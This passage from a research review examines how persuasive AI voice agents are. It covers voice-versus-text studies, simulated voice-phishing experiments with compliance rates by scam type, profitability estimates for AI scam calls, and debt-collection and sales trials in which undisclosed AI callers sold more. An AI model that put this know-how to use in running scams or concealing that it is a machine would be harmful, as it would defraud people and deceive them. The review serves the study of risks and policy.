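Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, in which GPT-5 argued by text or audio against people's views on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". Both the text conversations (32 people) and the audio conversations (24 people) changed opinions more than a control group's conversations on unrelated topics did. The totals imply that the control group had only nine people. The study did not compare text with audio directly, and its groups are too small to reveal a moderate difference between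 the two formats. People in the audio group also saw a transcript as they talked, so they could read the arguments as well as hear them.

### Male and female voices

The largest experiment with AI phone calls tested whether the apparent gender of the voice matters. Researchers had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI agents, according to *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from Brigham Young University in Utah. Each agent tried to change the person's mind about an assigned political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave them a male-sounding or female-sounding voice.

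This design solves a problem with studies of human persuaders. Preece explains in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* that men and women typically differ in how they argue as well as in how they sound, so it is hard to tell which difference causes a gap in persuasiveness. With an AI system, researchers can change the voice and keep the strategy the same.

On average, male and female voices were equally persuasive. But female voices, unlike male ones, were less persuasive when they argued for political positions that conflict with gender stereotypes. A hypothetical example is a female voice arguing for a larger army.

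The sound of a voice can matter even when the AI's instructions stay the same, and its effect depends on the message. Someone running an AI calling campaign could exploit this by choosing a different voice for each topic at no extra cost, whereas a human canvasser has only one voice.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether a voice adds to persuasion, because every participant heard one. The abstract also gives no figure for how much the calls changed opinions overall. That figure would be especially useful because the phone conversations were interactive and the sample was large.

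Jain and Wang also randomly assigned male and female voices in the 458 debates that students held aloud. The voice's gender had no detectable effect on how much the students said or the range of ideas they raised. Jain and Wang did not measure whether the AI changed the students' minds.

### The same message heard or read

Other experiments compare speech with text directly, but mostly with short messages and products. *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023) describes a series of them by Shwetha Mariadassou, Chris Bechler and Jonathan Levav, who gave people recommendations for products such as beer, brownies and blenders, either as audio or as text. People followed the spoken recommendations slightly but consistently more often, even when the voice was computer-generated.

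The researchers suspected that speech creates urgency because words disappear as soon as they are spoken. To test this, they showed people a written recommendation in which each word vanished shortly after it appeared. People followed it as often as they followed the spoken one. This supports the idea that speech adds time pressure and suggests that the voice itself may have contributed little. A phone call also adds pressure that these experiments did not include, because the caller is waiting for an answer.

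The results may not extend to longer arguments, because people chose soon after hearing a short, simple message and had little to remember. A listener who has to weigh several reasons can't go back over them and may lose track of them, which would put the persuader at a disadvantage. The results fit a request such as "read me the code now" better than an attempt to change someone's political views.

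Intonation may also matter. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people talked or typed to an agent that recommended a camera. One version of the voice matched its intonation to what the person already knew, as people do when they stress the word that carries new information. People who heard this voice had a better opinion of the brand afterward than those who used the text agent, apparently because the voice seemed more human and the advice more personal.

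Earlier comparisons of text and voice agents had produced mixed results, and poor synthetic speech may be one reason. If so, current voices can be more persuasive than those experiments suggest. But a better opinion of a camera brand is a minor outcome and does not show that anyone would have bought the camera.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested trust in information and did not try to persuade anyone. The 2,165 American participants asked what looked like an AI system 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same scripted answers on screen, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more human-like.

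The voice did not affect the other measures of trust. People who heard it rated the system as no more trustworthy overall, saw the same risk in relying on a wrong answer, and were just as likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. If they do check, the extra belief in the answers may do little harm, but on a phone call the caller can try to keep them from checking.

Research on human speakers also suggests that a voice may add little to persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite recent large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another study they cite, attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive, though people may enjoy being listened to.

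For fraud, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It gave participants either a recording or a transcript of a scam call, a design that can isolate the effect of hearing the words rather than reading them. But the participants were judging someone else's call, so they felt no pressure to answer the caller themselves.

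### Expressive voices and attachment

With AI companions and assistants, the main worry about voice is attachment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

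People with the engaging voice spent the most time with ChatGPT, averaging 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Speaking and listening take longer than reading, which may explain some of the difference, so it doesn't prove that people found the voices more attractive.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used a neutral or an engaging voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. The estimated difference in emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. These advantages shrank with heavier use. At high levels of use, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less contact with other people than text was.

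These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the voices led people to spend more time with the chatbot, and people who spent more time with it were more dependent at the end. Comparing people with equal usage therefore leaves out any harm that a voice does by increasing usage. Second, the researchers did not control how long people talked beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

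The trial can't isolate the effect of tone either, because the instructions for the two voices changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded. According to the instructions published in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), the engaging version was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral version was to be formal and efficient and keep its emotions in check.

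Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used data from the same trial to see whether people's preferences had changed. Participants could say they would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The share choosing an AI rose most among those who had discussed personal topics, from 31.6% to 43.2%, and did not rise among those who had discussed non-personal ones.

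Voice does not seem necessary for such a shift. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend five minutes typing about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had chatted with the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had chatted with a human.

None of these results measures persuasion. ChatGPT was not trying to change anyone's views or get them to do anything, and a person can become attached to an assistant and still reject its advice. But attachment could increase a persuader's influence by bringing people back for more conversations.

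### The missing comparison

Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents as sparse. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice before release, but compared it with human speakers. To settle whether a spoken voice adds to persuasion, researchers would need to randomly assign people to speak or type with the same AI persuader, under the same instructions, with a control group for each format. They would also need to keep transcripts off the screen during the spoken conversations.

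Comparing only a voice group with a text group would not be enough to explain a difference in persuasion, because speech changes both the sound and the speed of a conversation. A third group could read the AI's replies at speaking pace, with each word disappearing as in the Stanford experiments. The sound of the voice would add little if this text persuaded people equally well, but if the voice persuaded them more, its warmth or authority would be a more likely explanation.

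The experiment would also need to measure both actions and opinions. A voice agent could be worse at changing someone's mind about immigration because it delivers facts more slowly, but better at getting an immediate donation because of time pressure. The experiment would also have to record how many people leave each conversation early. A voice agent that is no more persuasive per minute could still have more influence if people find it harder to hang up than to close a chat window.

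## Simulated scam calls: how many people would comply

Researchers simulate voice phishing to measure how often it works, because they can't defraud people for a study. Some play recordings of scam calls and ask listeners what they would do. Others phone people and ask for personal information, either real or invented for the study.

The callers in these studies lie about who they are or what they want, so the compliance rates measure manipulation, which most results from the text experiments do not. The rates measure the efficacy of the manipulation but not the callers' propensity to manipulate, because the researchers decided which lies the callers would tell.

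### A survey of 4,100 Americans

Heiding and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 4,100 participants representative of American adults who use the internet. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 37 conditions, each with a recording or transcript of a single call. Participants then rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

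The AI callers used six voice models: Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Llama comes from Meta, where four of the eight authors work. The researchers used human voices as a baseline. They also gave some participants a harmless call instead of a scam, to separate reactions to the voice from reactions to the request.

Two of the five scam callers claimed to offer support, one for a MasterCard and the other for a Gmail account. A third asked for a donation. The fourth scam involved the police and a grandmother, and the fifth used a cloned voice to play a sister in distress.

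Overall, 16.5% of participants said that they would comply or were unsure.

| Scam | Odds of complying, compared with MasterCard | Share who would or might comply |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard support | 1 | about 10% (estimate) |
| Gmail support | no clear difference | about 10% (estimate) |
| Donation | about 3 times | about 24% (estimate); 32.6% with a human voice |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 times | 24.1% with a human voice |
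| Sister in distress, cloned voice | 5.33 times | 36.1% |

The estimates are based on odds, which are the share of people who would or might comply divided by the share who would not. For the sister scam, the odds are 36.1 to 63.9, or 0.565. Dividing by 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for the MasterCard scam, which means about 10% would or might comply.

All these figures include people who answered "unsure" as well as "yes", so the share who definitely expected to comply must be below 16.5%. If half of that 16.5% were unsure, the share would be about 8%. On a real call, an unsure person might pay, hang up or ring the bank to check.

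The figures for single conditions are also imprecise. If the groups were equal, each had about 111 people, so the 36.1% for the cloned sister has a margin of error of about 9 points. The ranking of the scams is more reliable than the exact percentages. Appeals to family or charity clearly did better than messages about an account.

The comparison doesn't show that voice cloning made the sister scam successful. The sister scam differed from the others in its story as well as its voice, and the donation request, which used a human voice and didn't involve a relative, did almost as well. The survey also played one recording to a hundred strangers, and it can't have sounded like each listener's own sister. The survey therefore couldn't test the main advantage of cloning, which is that the victim recognises the voice.

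*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested scam calls that used a cloned familiar voice on seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The combination was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work best with a family emergency. The sample is too small to give a compliance rate, and because the calls combined a familiar voice with a trusted number, the study can't separate their effects.

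### Persuasiveness mattered more than sounding human

In the harmless calls, listeners rated two AI voices, Sesame and ElevenLabs' cloned voice, about as human-like as a real human voice. Sesame scored higher than Llama, OpenAI and Gemini, but not clearly higher than Play.AI or the standard ElevenLabs voice.

When the call was a scam, the AI callers' ratings fell on all four scales: persuasiveness, trustworthiness, human-likeness and how positively people felt about the caller. The same happened with transcripts. The caller's request evidently made people suspicious, and they then judged everything else about the caller more harshly, including how human it seemed.

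The four ratings rose and fell together, but persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance. This held whether people thought the caller was an AI or a human.

This explanation is nearly circular. The same person rated the caller and predicted their own behaviour within a few minutes, and someone inclined to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive. Such ratings can also be misleading, as Frantzi and colleagues' experiment on feminism showed. More usefully, the study found that recognising an AI did not cancel out the effect of a good story. Someone who thinks a caller is a machine can still believe there is a problem with their account, because real companies also use automated callers.

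In 12 interviews that Heiding and colleagues held after their survey, several people said that the sound of the AI callers had made them more suspicious, and that the same conversation seemed less artificial in writing. Twelve interviews can't show how common that reaction is, and it may become rarer as synthetic voices improve.

### Suspicious of everyone

Participants also had to say whether the caller was an AI or a human. They labelled AI voices correctly 70.3% of the time, but human voices only 24.3–45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. Because they usually mistook human voices for AI, the 70.3% figure is not good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

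Averaging the two kinds of accuracy corrects for this tendency. The average is (70.3 + 24.3) / 2, or 47%, with the lower figure for human voices, and 58% with the higher one. Someone who tossed a coin, or who answered "AI" every time, would average 50%.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 unknown callers are AI systems. At these rates, a listener would correctly label 7 of the 10 AI callers, but would also label between 49 and 68 of the 90 humans as AI. Only 9–13% of the callers labeled as AI would be AI systems, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking callers at random.

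People labeled even Sesame, the hardest voice to identify, as AI 66.3% of the time. Transcripts had fewer clues, and people judged them with 53.0% accuracy.

People with more AI experience did not score higher. Those who never used AI scored 54.4%, and frequent users scored 51.2%. Those who never used voice assistants scored 53.9%, and frequent users scored 46.1%. These scores are all below 70.3%, so they presumably cover more than the AI recordings.

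Distrusting every unknown caller can still protect people from most scams, although they will sometimes hang up on their real bank. But the study asked participants about AI voices, so they may have been more suspicious than they would be of an everyday call.

### Which way the survey may be wrong

Compliance should be higher on real calls than in the survey, which used a recording. On a real call, a voice agent can respond to doubts, and the person has only seconds to decide. The survey also left out caller ID. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* reports ten phone-scam experiments on 3,000 people at a university who didn't know they were being tested. A faked caller ID significantly increased the number who gave away their Social Security number, which Americans use for tax and credit.

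In other respects the survey makes the caller's job easier than it would be in a real scam. As in the text experiments, participants had agreed to take part, so real scammers would succeed on a much smaller share of the calls they place.

Stated intentions could understate or overstate how many people would comply. Few people like to admit that they would fall for a scam, particularly after recognising it as one. But answering "yes" or "unsure" in a survey carries no risk, and some people in any online survey click without thinking. Careless answers matter most where compliance is low, so they could make up a good part of the 10% for the MasterCard scam.

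People were probably more alert because they knew they were in a study, which asked them to judge the caller's honesty. Being in a study also meant that nothing bad could happen to them.

An advantage of recordings is that researchers can change a single feature of the call. For example, in *Exploring the Impact of Ethnicity on Susceptibility to Voice Phishing* (2023), Ray, Saha and colleagues gave 140 people scam messages in AI-generated voices with four different accents. But ethics limit what researchers can play to people. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a test of whether listeners recognise AI voices, used only the openings of scam calls and left out the request.

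### Results from live calls

Three studies used live conversations, and each avoided some of the survey's weaknesses. In *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), an AI system phoned 240 people playing a secretary at an invented company. Each person took three calls, and in one of them the AI tried to get the chief executive's direct number, a password or the secretary's Social Security number. All of this information was made up.

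*A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, by Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, used human callers who asked for real information. The 186 participants were students at the University of California, Irvine, who knew they would get a scam call within the next three months. The callers pretended to work for the university and phoned from a campus number.

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) came closest to a real scam. The researchers sent letters and emails to 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 85.6, and tried to phone each of them twice. A human agent from an invented government agency told them of suspicious activity on their retirement benefits file. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing but did not know that this was a test.

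| Study | Caller | People | What counted as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Recordings and transcripts, mostly AI | 4,100 US adults | Saying "yes" or "unsure" | 16.5% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Live AI | 240 people playing a secretary | Giving fictitious data | 52% |
| Harris and colleagues | Live human | 186 forewarned students | Giving their own data | 31% |
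| Yu and colleagues | Live human | 644 older adults, unaware | Giving their own data | 12% of all, about 38% of those reached |

The rates vary mainly because the studies counted different things. Only 203 of the 644 older people the researchers tried to reach answered or called back, so the same result can be reported as 12% of everyone or 38% of those who responded. Yu and colleagues' headline figure is 16.4%, the share of all 644 who either spoke to the agent without scepticism or gave information. Its closeness to the survey's 16.5% is a coincidence, because the survey figure is a share of only the people who heard or read a call.

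Whether the data are real makes an even larger difference. In the AI study, half of the secretaries who were asked for a Social Security number gave it (40 of 80), compared with 1 of 58 students. The most likely reason is that the secretaries were reading out a number that belonged to nobody. The students were also younger and had a human caller, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Forewarning doesn't explain it either, since 40% of the secretaries still gave the number after the strongest warnings. The 52% is therefore much better evidence of how well an AI system can hold a deceptive conversation than of how many people would give it their own sensitive information.

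The students' answers depended heavily on what the caller asked for. Three quarters gave their email address (33 of 44) and about half gave their postal address (17 of 33), but none of 17 gave a driver's licence number. The overall 31% averages very different requests, most of them for information a fraudster could find elsewhere. A fraudster may still want this information, because an address or a student's course list makes the next call more believable.

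The older people in Yu and colleagues' test were less guarded. Close to 5% of the 644 participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, or about 15% of those who talked to the agent at all. Compliance was associated with lower awareness of scams and lower financial literacy. Of the 106 people who complied or showed no scepticism, 91 did not have dementia, so dementia can't account for most of these cases. The 106 included 12 of the 17 people who phoned the agency themselves after its letters and emails, compared with half of those who answered a call.

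There is no equally realistic test of an AI caller on older adults. The nearest evidence comes from email. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked a link in an AI-written phishing message.

These live results make the survey's 16.5% look plausible for people who stay on the line, though it may be too low for harmless-looking requests and too high for the most sensitive ones. None of the three studies asked for money, so the only figures for payments come from people saying what they would do.

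### Warnings and unspoken doubts

Figueiredo and colleagues ran their experiment in four waves of 60 people, strengthening the warning after each wave. With no warning, 77% gave the information. The share fell to 58% when the instructions said not to reveal confidential information to unknown callers, and to 38% when they listed examples such as passwords. It fell to 33% in the last wave, when a video added that phone fraudsters had already targeted the company.

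The waves ran one after another, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the decline is large and steady. The decline may also overstate the effect of warnings, because participants had read the instructions minutes before the calls. The student results are a partial check on this, with 30% complying when the call came one to two months after the warning and 32% when it came two to three months after. Harris and colleagues had expected a larger rise as people forgot. But they had no unwarned group, so the warning may have worn off within the first month or may have had little effect from the start.

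Of the 116 secretaries who withheld the information, 48 never refused outright but offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for an email. These responses avoid an awkward confrontation and give someone time to check.

After the researchers revealed that the callers had been AI, 82% of people said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges, though some of this may be hindsight. The callers' delays, which averaged more than 2.1 seconds per reply in a quarter of the calls, did not help them sound human. Even allowing for hindsight, many people must have complied with a caller they took for a machine, which fits the survey's finding that a believable story matters more than a human-sounding voice.

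People may also keep their doubts to themselves. In live interviews for *Hello, It's Me* (2021), one interviewer spoke with a fairly poor synthetic voice. No participant showed suspicion at the time, but afterwards one said the voice had been obviously fake, and others said it had seemed strange. Some explained that mentioning it would have felt wrong. They had met the researchers in a trusted setting, which an unknown caller lacks, but politeness may well help a scammer too.

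### AI compared with human callers

Neither kind of study shows that AI callers are better than people at fraud. In Heiding and colleagues' survey, the best AI voices received ratings similar to those of human voices, and occasionally slightly higher. Figueiredo and colleagues compared compliance directly, but only in a small test. They hired a professional ethical hacker, whom companies pay to test their security, to phone 20 people who had received the strongest warnings. The hacker obtained the Social Security number from 10 of them, and the AI system had obtained it from 8 of 20.

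The difference could easily be due to chance. But the groups were so small that the test can't rule out the hacker being better by 40 points, or the AI by 20, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal.

AI's clear advantage over human experts in text came from delivering a lot of information, which a short scam call doesn't require. The calls that tried to obtain information lasted 109 seconds on average, and the successful ones 92. Heiding and colleagues likewise think the main risk at present is the low cost of automated calls, though they don't rule out superhuman persuasion by future systems.

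### Would it be profitable?

Heiding and colleagues estimate that scam calls made by a human paid American wages would lose $27 an hour. Calls made with the Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI voice models would also lose money, while those made with Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would earn roughly $1–3 an hour. The fraudster would first have to build the system. The researchers assume this would take 260 hours, or five hours a week for a year, at an engineer's wage of $62 an hour, for a total of $16,120.

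Dividing that sum by the daily profit gives the time needed to recover it, which Heiding and colleagues put at 226 days for ElevenLabs, 282 for Gemini and 655 for Sesame. These figures assume round-the-clock calling. ElevenLabs's 226 days are 5,424 hours, so its hourly profit must be $16,120 / 5,424, or $2.97. The table gives the same calculation for the other two and shows how the result changes with other working hours.

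| Voice model | Profit per hour | One line, 24 hours a day | One line, 8 hours a day | 20 lines, 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $2.97 | 226 days | 678 days | 34 days |
| Gemini | $2.38 | 282 days | 846 days | 42 days |
| Sesame | $1.03 | 655 days | 1,965 days | 98 days |

Calling around the clock is unrealistic because few people answer the phone at night. With an eight-hour day, a single line would take about two to five years to recover the development cost. But software can hold many conversations at once, so that cost is a minor obstacle for anyone who can find enough people to call.

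The hourly profit is the weaker part of the calculation. Voice models now cost roughly $3–5 an hour. If Heiding and colleagues assumed similar prices, a profit of $1–3 means that an hour of calls brings in about $4–8. If only half as many people paid as they assume, revenue would halve and even the best of the three models would at most break even. Running more lines would then only increase the fraudster's losses. A scam that takes more from each victim would raise the profit. The result therefore depends on how many people actually pay and how much, which a survey can't measure.

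Falling prices for AI voices make scam calls more profitable. Figueiredo and colleagues' scam calls cost $0.39 each, or about $12.70 per hour of conversation, mostly for the synthetic voice. Grok Voice 3.0 now costs $4.80 an hour before telephone charges. The difference, about $7.90 an hour, is larger than the entire hourly profit that Heiding and colleagues estimated.

The comparison with human callers depends on American wages, but Figueiredo and colleagues point out that scam call centres are often in places where labour is cheap. If a human caller brings in the same $4–8 an hour as an AI system, the calls break even at a wage of $4–8. The $27 loss would then imply an American wage of $31–35, which is realistic. At $2 an hour, roughly what many people in lower-income countries work for, a human caller would make the organisers a profit of $2–6 an hour, at least as much as the voice models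 do.

Some callers earn even less. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists who documented people abducted and forced to work in scam factories in Southeast Asia. A voice agent saves little money per hour of calls for criminals who pay their callers almost nothing. It is more useful for expanding their operations, because they could add lines within minutes and call people in languages none of their workers speak.

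## Trials on real phone calls

In trials on real phone calls, a company calls its own customers or borrowers, assigns each of them to a machine or a human caller at random or by a fixed rule, and records what they do next. The people called did not volunteer and do not know they are in a study. They are dealing with their own money and can hang up at any time. In the text experiments, by contrast, researchers paid volunteers to chat, and in most of the scam simulations people knew they were in a study.

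Researchers have less control over these trials because the company chooses the task and the script. The trials usually compare AI callers with human callers and don't include a group that gets no call, so they show which caller gets better results but not how much either one changed what people did. Most of the AI callers tested also predate the language models that did so well in text.

### Debt collection in China

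The most detailed evidence comes from a Chinese online lender that has used AI callers since 2018. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the lender's records of more than 22 million late payments from April 2021 onwards.

The lender starts phoning on the second day after a missed due date. The AI checks the borrower's name, states the amount owed and asks for payment within two hours. It then sorts the reply into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and answers from a script for that category. It warns of late fees, a worse credit record and more calls, and it may mention contacting the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues. Most of this pressure is based on real consequences. The two-hour deadline is closer to manipulation, because the AI extends it to the end of the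 day as soon as the borrower asks.

Choi and colleagues studied versions of the AI caller from 2021 and 2022, which predate current language models and had a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. The human callers also had templates, but they could depart from them and were paid more when they collected more.

Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount each type of caller collected, counting later payments as worth slightly less. A gap of 9 percentage points means the AI collected 9 yuan less for every 100 yuan overdue. They used two methods to make the comparison fair, and both cover only borrowers who had been late before.

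One comparison, a regression discontinuity design, uses the lender's rule for assigning callers. Nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay stayed with AI callers permanently, while larger debts went to human callers by day 6 at the latest. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at the threshold should come from the difference in callers. Choi and colleagues had data on over a million debts of 100 to 500 yuan, and found no jump at the threshold in the other borrower and loan characteristics they checked.

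The other comparison is a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month the lender set aside a random 10% of these cases. Humans handled half of them from the start. AI callers handled the other half until day 5, when humans took over.

| Days past due | Small debts: shortfall with AI throughout (points) | Larger debts: shortfall with AI until day 5, then humans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
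| 5 | – | 12 |
| 10 | – | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | about 5 | 0.7 |

By day 5 of the randomised experiment, human callers had collected about 50% of the overdue money and the AI about 38%. After humans took over from the AI, they closed most of the gap within days, but the remaining 0.8 percentage points barely shrank over the following eleven months.

The AI never caught up with human callers on small debts. Its true disadvantage on day 2 was probably larger than the measured 4 points, because AI callers also handled some of the debts just above the threshold in the first few days. The gap later narrowed from 9 points to about 5, perhaps because the AI kept calling people almost twice a day for the whole year while the human callers called less often. Among borrowers with good credit scores, the AI trailed by only about 2 points in the long run. Choi and colleagues suggest that these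 borrowers mainly need a reminder, which a machine can give, while the others need persuading.

Some borrowers would have paid after the lender's text messages or without any contact, and every group received calls, so the 38% does not measure persuasion.

Once Choi and colleagues subtracted the human callers' salaries, the difference between human and AI callers on small debts was no longer statistically clear after about eight months. On larger debts, weighted by the amount overdue, humans were still better value. This suggests that a less persuasive AI caller can be good enough when each call is worth little.

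### Promises to a machine

To find out why the AI did worse, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered on day 2 of the randomised experiment. Borrowers were about as likely to end a human's call within ten seconds as an AI's, so immediate hang-ups don't explain the gap. But the AI's calls averaged 28 seconds, 31 seconds less than the humans' after adjusting for the time of day. The AI got a promise to pay from about 44% of borrowers, 21 percentage points lower than the humans' rate, and the share of borrowers who paid the same day was 18 points lower.

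Borrowers also kept their promises to the AI less often. By the end of the day, those who had promised a human they would pay were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid than those who had promised an AI. Among borrowers who made no promise, the difference between human and AI callers was only 6 points.

Choi and colleagues propose that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine than by one to a person. They may feel they owe a machine nothing, or find it less embarrassing to break their word to one. If the AI had only been bad at getting promises, the promises it did get should have come mainly from people who were about to pay anyway, and those people would have kept them.

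A survey experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries offers some support. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, compared reactions to human and AI contact. Participants saw human contact as fairer and more likely to make people give something in return, but also more stigmatizing. Trust did not differ between the two. A debtor who feels less ashamed in front of a machine may be more comfortable but also feel less pressure to pay.

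There are less interesting explanations for part of the gap:

- **Wrong labels.** A research assistant who read 100 calls that the AI had recorded as promises found no promise in 16 of them. Correcting for such errors would remove roughly 3 of the 20 points.
- **Follow-up calls.** When the AI rang back someone who had promised to pay, it did so after 214 minutes on average, compared with about 95 for a typical human caller. It also left longer intervals between calls in general. By Choi and colleagues' most generous estimate, these differences account for about 3 of the 9 points on day 2.
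- **Calls to relatives and colleagues.** Human callers used these more often until April 2022, when the lender stopped all such calls before day 5. The AI's shortfall by day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 after it.

Most of the gap remains after all this, but the idea about promises is still a hypothesis, because the AI also had a poorer script and understood less of what people said, and borrowers decided for themselves whether to promise. A proper test would have the same caller get promises from people who believe it is human and from people who know it is not.

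If the idea is right, people are better protected from some callers than others. A debt collector, a charity or a campaign often needs people to do something after they hang up. A fraudster tries to get a security code or a money transfer before the call ends, so it doesn't matter how binding a promise would feel later.

The AI calls may also have damaged the lender's relationship with its borrowers. Among borrowers whom only humans had called, 60% missed their next monthly payment. Those whom the AI had called first were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss it, and a year later they were still 1.3 points more likely to miss a payment.

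Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start has this effect. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend paid 1.5 points less that day, and those who got an inexperienced human caller paid 1.1 points less, but both groups soon caught up. The AI's initial shortfall was at least six times as large, so these comparisons don't show that the AI was uniquely damaging. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an equally ineffective human caller might do the same lasting harm. Borrowers may have learned in those first days that they could ignore the lender's calls.

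### What a company gains by hiding the machine

AI did much better in an older experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. The caller followed a highly structured script and offered to renew a loan. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient human callers and four times as much as inexperienced ones.

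When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers became curt and ended the call sooner. They judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed.

A company that would make 100 sales with an undisclosed chatbot would therefore make about 20 if it disclosed the chatbot. To get back to 100, it would have to call nearly five times as many people. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* notes that chatbots have almost no marginal cost, so the extra calls are cheap, but a lender has only so many customers with a loan to renew. Hiding the chatbot does the company no harm unless someone finds out. A company that discloses voluntarily also risks losing business to competitors that don't, which is one argument for requiring disclosure by law.

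Luo and colleagues found that the loss was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call. A rule that requires disclosure but sets no deadline for it would let companies wait until the customer is interested. The loss was also smaller among customers who had used AI before, so it may have shrunk as AI became common.

AI agents that don't disclose that they are AI can also be effective at collecting debts. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, by Fang, Chang and colleagues, describes two randomised experiments with a loan-collection firm. The AI agents did not disclose that they were AI and were instructed to display particular emotions. They collected 49–94% more than human workers when the emotion suited the case, which meant being positive with borrowers who were slightly late and negative with those who were repeatedly late. When the emotion didn't suit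 the case, the AI agents did worse than humans because they still followed their instructions.

The AI outperformed human collectors by more when expressing negative emotions than positive ones. Human collectors find it draining to sound displeased all day, and they do it less consistently. But the borrower is dealing with a machine that passes for a person and has been instructed to sound displeased because that works. This fits the definition of manipulation better than anything in the Chinese lender's scripts, and it was also more profitable.

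More recent evidence suggests that disclosing that an agent is an AI need not ruin a sale, at least in writing. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 live websites of Javo, a text-based sales agent introduced to visitors as an AI shopping assistant. On the 20 sites that also had human staff on live chat, 11.26% of visitors who engaged with Javo bought or signed up for something, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with a human. Across the sites that sell directly, offering Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with offering no agent.

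Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. The trial also had no version in which Javo hid that it was a machine, so it can't show how disclosure affected the results. Its customers had come to the website to shop, which gave them more reason to put up with a machine than someone who gets an unexpected phone call.

### Choosing the words and the voice

AI callers also make it easy to test which way of asking works best. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised experiments with 123,946 outbound chatbot calls. The experiments varied the wording of the request, the tone, and the apparent age and gender of the voice.

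Plain statements worked better than questions or rhetorical phrasing. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one. The apparent age of the voice made no difference overall, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. The American experiment on political phone calls also found no overall difference between male and female voices.

The best voice depended on the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. With so many combinations, some of the differences are probably due to chance, so a company would need to repeat the tests before relying on them.

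But these trials are easy to repeat. An operator of voice agents can change a setting for a random half of the next 10,000 calls and keep whichever version brings in more money. If a false deadline or a worried tone raises sales, a system that keeps the best-performing version will end up using it unless someone has ruled it out, even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

Every caller in these experiments was a voice chatbot, so the experiments don't show whether voice is more persuasive than text, or whether AI is more persuasive than a human.

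### Callers built on current language models

No published trial yet seems to have compared voice agents built on current language models with human callers at getting people to pay, buy or vote. The available evidence covers related tasks.

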